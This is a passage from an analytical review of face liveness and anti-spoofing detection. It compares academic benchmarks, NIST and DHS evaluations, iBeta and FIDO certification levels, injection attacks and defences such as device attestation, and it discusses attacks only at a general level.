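In *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2021) report that their single network, UniFAD, outperformed specialised detectors and a combination of them. UniFAD groups 25 attack types by similarity. It caught 94.73% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.2% of live faces, and it identified the broad category of an attack with 97.37% accuracy. Its data came from several merged datasets, so differences between them may have improved its results.

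Liu and colleagues compared separate and joint training by testing the networks on new datasets. They trained one specialist network on three datasets of physical attacks, another on one deepfake dataset, and a joint network on all four. The table gives each mean EER over five test datasets, three physical and two digital, calculated from the individual results.

| Network | Two specialists (%) | One joint network (%) |
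|---|---|---|
| MesoNet | 39.9 | 42.1 |
| CDCN++ | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| DeepPixBiS | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| Xception | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CoOp | 27.1 | 27.5 |
| CLIP | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| FA³-CLIP | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| HiPTune | 16.1 | 12.3 |

Joint training raised the error for five of the eight networks. HiPTune improved the most, mainly because its EER on the Celeb-DF deepfake dataset fell from 28.8% to 12.2%. Its EER on DFDC, the other deepfake dataset, rose from 20.9% to 24.9%. Training on both physical and digital attacks therefore does not reliably make a network better at detecting either.

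The comparison favours the specialists, because each was tested only on the family of attacks it was built for. A bank would have to run both on every customer and reject anyone flagged by either. If each independently rejected 2% of live faces by mistake, together they would reject almost 4%. A fair test would run both specialists on the same mixed data and compare them with the joint network at an equal BPCER.

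New recording conditions remain a problem even when the training data includes both physical and digital attacks. HiPTune had an ACER of 32.9% when trained on UniAttackData and UniAttackData+ and tested on JFSFDB, a collection of nine other datasets. When trained on UniAttackData+ and JFSFDB and tested on UniAttackData, its error was much lower, at 8.6%, but this result is less informative because UniAttackData and UniAttackData+ share people and source videos.

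### Attackers and channels outside the tests

The adversarial faces in UniAttackData and its successor are fixed files, made by altering videos of live people and labelled as fake. A detector can therefore succeed by recognising the noise that particular algorithms leave. Neither benchmark includes attacks adapted to the detector under test, so a low APCER on these faces does not show that the detector would resist such attacks.

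They also assign each attack to one family, physical or digital, although an attacker can combine the two by playing a deepfake on a phone in front of the camera. A detector trained on separate examples of each may or may not recognise the combination.

The benchmarks also don't test the channel from the camera to the server. If an attacker injected one of UniAttackData's live videos into a bank's app, a detector that judges only the image should accept it. To reject it, the bank needs either evidence of where the video came from, such as a cryptographic signature from a trusted camera, or a challenge that an old recording can't satisfy.

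## Independent tests and reports from deployed systems

In most of the experiments above, the researchers who built a detector also chose the test attacks, usually from public datasets that any developer can use for training. Independent laboratories collect their own attacks and do not release the images. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technology tests, which run software on stored images, from scenario tests, in which volunteers use the systems under simulated conditions. Technology tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but scenario tests include the phones, lighting and user behaviour that a real service has to handle.

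### NIST's test of passive software

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the largest technology test. Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms that 45 developers had submitted in January and February 2023, so the results are for software that is now nearly four years old. They used about 20,000 attacks in nine categories and 21,000 live presentations, mostly still images. All 82 algorithms had a function for detecting impersonation, and 27 had a separate one for detecting evasion.

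NIST did not tell developers which attacks it would use, although public sources describe all of them. As Liu and colleagues use the terms, the attacks may have been unseen but were not unknown. After the test, NIST named only the three types that several developers detected well. It kept the others secret to discourage developers from tuning their software to them.

The table shows the lowest APCER (%) any algorithm achieved while wrongly rejecting 1% of live faces. A dash means NIST did not use the attack to test impersonation.

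| Attack | Images in the evasion test | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or replay, frame and hands usually visible | 1,417 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Print or replay, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0 | 5 |
| Protective face mask | 1,209 | – | 0 |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 3,310 | 7 | 13 |
| Undisclosed type 2 | 105 | – | 12 |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13 | 62 |
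| Undisclosed type 5 | 256 | – | 0 |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,629 | 1.2 | 14 |
| Undisclosed type 9 | 6,473 | – | 5.2 |

Each figure comes from the algorithm that did best on that attack, so no single product performed as well as the table suggests. Only a small percentage of the algorithms detected attacks well, and only one developer did well on type 5. The best result on silicone masks may also be partly due to luck, since it was the best of 82 results on 207 pictures.

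Zooming in on prints and replays to hide the frame and the attacker's hands raised every algorithm's error rate, in some cases by a lot. Commercial software thus seems to rely partly on such cues, as did the academic network that Neto and colleagues found responding to a pin.

The high error on type 4 depends heavily on the threshold. One algorithm missed only 1% of these attacks in the evasion test, but it rejected 19.1% of live faces, which a casino might accept but an automatic border gate could not. At a BPCER of 1%, the same algorithm must have missed at least 62% of the attacks, since no algorithm missed fewer.

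The best algorithm had an error rate of 13% on the same 619 images when the task was to detect impersonation. Part of the gap may be because three times as many algorithms attempted that task. However, algorithms that attempted both tasks also had different error rates on each for the same attacks, so developers probably designed the two functions for different fakes.

Ngan and colleagues also added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack and most types of evasion attack, which suggests the algorithms make different mistakes. Many algorithms did better on videos than on stills, but the test included only 10 videos of silicone masks and 54 of replays. False rejections varied between racial groups and sexes, with no obvious pattern across algorithms.

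### Scenario tests by the Department of Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested commercial systems with volunteers at the Maryland Test Facility. Its 2024 demonstration included six active and 15 passive systems, 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes large differences between the systems. One had an error rate of 88% on printouts and screen replays, the most familiar attacks, while the median was 2%. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack.

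The active systems accepted between 41% and 94% of live users, with a median of 85%. Their error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. The worst passive system accepted 62% of live users, but the median one accepted all of them. Systems could stop every attack without rejecting large numbers of live users. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, one of the passive systems that stopped every attack also met the usability threshold on several devices.

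DHS followed this with the Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025, which tested 6 active and 12 passive systems. Paravision (2026), a vendor that took part, reports that the test used 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. Class A covers printouts and screen replays, class B covers masks and cut-out photos, and class C covers attacks that need special hardware or more money.

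Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems met the DHS threshold for accepted attacks, compared with three of the six active systems. The table shows three of the best systems under the labels DHS gave them.

| System | APCER (%) | BPCER (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P9, passive | 1.7 | Below 0.5 | 2.3 |
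| A5, active | 3.3 | 4.8 | 23 |
| A2, active | 0 | About 6 | Within the 20-second goal |

P9 and A5 met every threshold, while A2 narrowly missed the BPCER threshold of 5%. Paravision, which made P9, reports that the next-best passive system had an APCER eight times as high as P9's, or roughly 14%. Paravision may have chosen the most flattering comparison, but a buyer who picked the second-best passive product would still have been much less secure.

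Two passive systems stopped every attack in 2024, and none did in 2025. The systems and attacks changed between the two years, so these results do not mean that the technology got worse.

Attacks that took more effort were not always harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports the vendor's claim that its passive system, P2, blocked all class C attacks. Yet P2 exceeded the overall limit on accepted attacks, so it must have accepted too many of the lower-effort ones. The classes rank attacks by the effort they require from the attacker, and a printed photo may be harder for a network to detect than an elaborate mask.

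In September 2026, DHS extended the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The 2024 and 2025 error rates should not be taken as estimates for those attacks.

The Center for Identification Technology Research (CITeR) organised another benchmark with Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Mitek's passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* that the vendor Mitek performed well. One vendor's result does not show how much products vary, and that variation was the most important finding of the DHS tests.

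### Live users in poor light

Howard and colleagues looked more closely at false rejections. They photographed 634 volunteers in September 2024 with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, then ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. Customers were already using at least eight of the nine. The vendors had set all nine systems to reject 1% of live users.

The researchers compared office lighting with near darkness, with a staff member guiding the volunteer in both. In another condition, volunteers followed on-screen instructions and an app took the picture automatically. The table shows the BPCER, in percent, on the worst phone for four of the nine systems. The last row counts how many of the nine stayed below 3% on all phones.

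| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44 | 24 | 31 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| F | 5 | 39 | 50 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Systems below 3% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

System C rejected nobody in good light, but in low light it rejected 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. A test on one phone in a well-lit office would have missed this failure. The academic tests with held-out datasets had already suggested that a threshold chosen in one set of conditions can fail in another, and the same thing happened here with products on sale.

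A statistical model of all the results gives smaller effects for a typical system, with an estimated BPCER of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The figure for automatic capture doesn't isolate the effect of the app, because the lighting in that condition was also warmer and came more directly from the front.

Howard and colleagues included no attacks in this experiment, so a system that accepted everybody would have had a perfect score. The results therefore cannot show whether G is also the most secure of the nine systems. They do show why an operator might loosen a threshold after customers complain, which would reduce security in a way that only a test with attacks would reveal.

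### What laboratory certification covers

Vendors often advertise that a laboratory has tested their product to "Level 1" or "Level 2" of ISO/IEC 30107-3. Rijo points out that the standard does not define these levels. They come from iBeta, a commercial laboratory that NIST's accreditation programme audits. The terms below are from Rijo's account.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make an attack | 8 hours | 24 hours |
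| Typical attacks | Photographs, paper masks, video on a phone | Silicone, latex and resin masks |
| Highest share of attacks accepted, complete system | 15% | 7% |
| Highest share of live users rejected | 15% | 15% |

iBeta's limit on rejected users is recent. It originally had no limit and then set one of 20%, so a product that passed earlier may have rejected many legitimate users. iBeta states that its reports show conformance, not certification, and it corrected its wording after an audit in March 2019.

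At Level 1, testers alternate 150 attacks with 50 genuine presentations, and a system can pass even if 22 of the attacks succeed, because the limit is 15%. An attacker with a 15% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 56% chance of getting in at least once in five attempts. At the Level 2 limit of 7%, that chance would be 30%. Remote attackers often have several attempts because, as *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) notes, they can work in private and repeat an attack cheaply.

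The result also depends on which part of the product the laboratory tested. iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* distinguish tests of the anti-spoofing part alone from tests of a complete system with a recogniser. The 15% and 7% limits apply to complete systems, where an attack succeeds only if it also matches the victim. If an anti-spoofing network accepts 30% of masks but the recogniser rejects half of those for not looking enough like the victim, the system accepts 15% and stays within the Level 1 limit. Someone who made masks with a better likeness could raise that to 30% without deceiving the anti-spoofing network any more often.

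Many products accept no attacks in testing, which is much better than the limits require. If all 150 attacks in a test fail, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.4% at 95% confidence, assuming each attack is an independent trial. The trials are less independent if the testers reuse the same fakes. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a test of this size that used only six subjects.

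The 50 genuine presentations are even weaker evidence, because a system that rejects none of them could still have a true BPCER of about 7%. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) reports that the vendor of A2 had earlier obtained 0% for both kinds of error at iBeta's Levels 1 and 2. In the DHS rally, A2 rejected 3.4% of live users on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones. The two results are consistent, because a small test can easily miss an error rate of this size.

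The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, runs a similar scheme. According to the revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the number of attack species at level B rose from six to eight in 2021, while the number of people enrolled for the attack tests fell from 25 to 15. In August 2023, the alliance added deepfake videos at levels A and B. Products that passed earlier did not have to be tested against them, even though deepfakes already existed.

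The levels limit an attacker's time and materials, but a criminal who expects to empty a bank account can spend 200 hours on a mask. The usual Level 1 and 2 attacks don't include perturbations computed against the network, such as the coloured light of Cao and colleagues. A pass is good evidence that a system resists the particular fakes in the test, but like a low error on known attacks in the academic experiments, it may not carry over to other kinds of fakes.

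### Tests of injection detection

FIDO's deepfake tests show deepfakes on a screen in front of the camera, which is still a presentation attack, so they do not cover injection. NIST and iBeta's anti-spoofing tests also concern attacks in front of the camera. Separate tests of injection detection are newer. Rijo lists a European specification for them, CEN/TS 18099, which appeared in 2025, before the ISO/IEC project had finished its own standard.

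In October 2026, one product from Idemia Public Security blocked every attack in an evaluation by the laboratory BixeLab. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) describes the vendors with confirmed compliance as an exclusive group. Blocking every attack is stronger evidence of security when there are more attempts. If all 10 of 10 attempts fail, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, compared with about 0.4% if all 1,000 of 1,000 fail.

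This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is a poor assumption for injection attacks. A method that gets past an app will often keep working until the developer changes the app. The variety of methods tested therefore matters more than the percentage blocked, and a thousand attempts with one method may reveal less than ten attempts with ten different methods.

Many video services have no such protection to test. DHS, which conducts immigration interviews and identity checks online, warns that Microsoft Teams, Zoom and Webex let a participant substitute a virtual camera without anyone else noticing, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*. DHS has asked developers for software that would show participants whether a video is authentic and warn them if its security changes during a call.

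### Attacks on services in use

A few researchers have attacked commercial services directly, including Cao and colleagues with coloured light and Kim and colleagues with generated profile pictures. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the security researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo bypassed all eight finance apps and all five biometric software kits they examined on Android. Finding one successful method for each product shows that the weakness exists, but not what share of ordinary criminals' attempts would succeed.

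Criminals who can obtain finished tools do not need to develop such methods themselves. In August 2026, Cybernews researchers found an Android toolkit that makes stored photos and videos appear to be a live camera feed during "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the identity checks that banks must carry out (Okunytė, 2026, *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems*). The toolkit shows that injection is a practical threat outside the laboratory. Its existence does not establish how many people have used it, which services it gets past or how often it fails.

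In a fraud case from the same month, Spain's national police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people to obtain digital certificates, which serve as legally recognised electronic signatures. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he allegedly used deepfakes, altered photographs and forged documents in live video checks. The face-changing software failed briefly, and the camera recorded his real face.

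The case supports the warning about repeated attempts, since the suspect allegedly made more attempts than there were victims. Police attribute 38 attempts to him, but the number that succeeded could be any number up to 38. He was exposed by a failure in his own software, and without that failure the attempts might never have appeared in any statistics.

This problem affects all figures from deployed systems. Suppose a bank's anti-spoofing network flags 900 attacks in a year, and customers later report 10 frauds that it missed. The bank might calculate an APCER of 10/910, or 1.1%. If another 90 accounts belong to invented or stolen identities that nobody has reported, the true figure is 100/1,000, or 10%. The bank cannot tell from its own records which figure is correct.

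If a bank counts only the attacks it flags and the number doubles from one year to the next, criminals may be attacking more often, or the bank may have installed a better detector. Vendors' reports of rapidly growing deepfake fraud are therefore ambiguous, even when the counts are accurate.

Companies may also count different things. One may use "deepfake" for any altered selfie, and another only for a face swap. Singal (2026) reports in *Beyond ‘deepfake’* that the identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo have published a classification of selfie fraud to give the industry a common language. Common categories would make companies' counts easier to compare, but the counts would still omit undetected fraud.

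### Sensors, challenges and device attestation

Instead of improving the network that classifies the image, services can also add sensors that record information an ordinary photograph lacks. A depth sensor directly measures whether a face is flat, which should make most prints and replays easy to detect. Masks have real depth, but some materials that resemble skin in visible light may look different under infrared.

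The evidence for sensors is mainly descriptions of how they work. CITeR (2025), for instance, describes the iPhone's depth camera, which takes ordinary images and depth measurements in random order to counter physical and digital fakes. NIST excluded such hardware from its test, so its error rates do not show how much a depth or infrared sensor would help. Sensors also do not guarantee protection against an attacker who can alter the data they produce, as Chen and colleagues showed by attacking the multi-camera detector CMFL. Many services also have no control over the camera. Ngan and colleagues give the example of a passport office that receives a photograph taken in a shop.

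Random challenges are meant to defeat recordings, because a stored video cannot respond to an instruction the attacker did not foresee. CITeR distinguishes voluntary responses, such as smiling at a given moment or repeating random words, from involuntary ones, such as the reflection of coloured light or a change in pupil size. A voluntary challenge offers less protection against live face-swapping software, since the attacker can turn their own head and the software can copy the movement.

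The DHS rally provides the best independent comparison of active and passive systems. Three of the six active systems met the threshold for accepted attacks, compared with one of the 12 passive ones. With so few systems, this is weak evidence in favour of challenges, since chance alone would put at least three of the four successes in the active group about one time in 12.

The active group also included a system without challenges. A2, which stopped every attack, requires no gestures, according to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation*. DHS tested the active systems' whole capture process but gave the passive systems images that had already been taken. Control over the camera may therefore explain the difference as well as instructions to the user would.

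Academic evidence on challenge-response checks is scarce because every test needs live participants. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* tested one such check with seven people. The drawbacks of active systems are better established than their benefits. In the 2024 demonstration, active systems failed for far more live users than passive systems did, particularly older users.

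Device attestation addresses injection. Secure hardware in the phone signs a statement about the device's condition, which lets the bank check that the operating system and app are genuine. If the signature also covers the camera's output, the bank can reject video from another source. Kimery (2026) reports in *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* that Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, is adding cryptographic and device-based defences along with digital driving licences. This is evidence that the defences are being adopted, but it doesn't show how many attacks they stop.

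Measuring that effect would require comparing successful injections with and without attestation, including those by attackers who switch to older phones or computers. A service that accepts customers without a suitable phone has to offer them another route, which attackers can also use. Attestation also does not stop presentation attacks, because an unmodified phone will sign a video of someone wearing a silicone mask.
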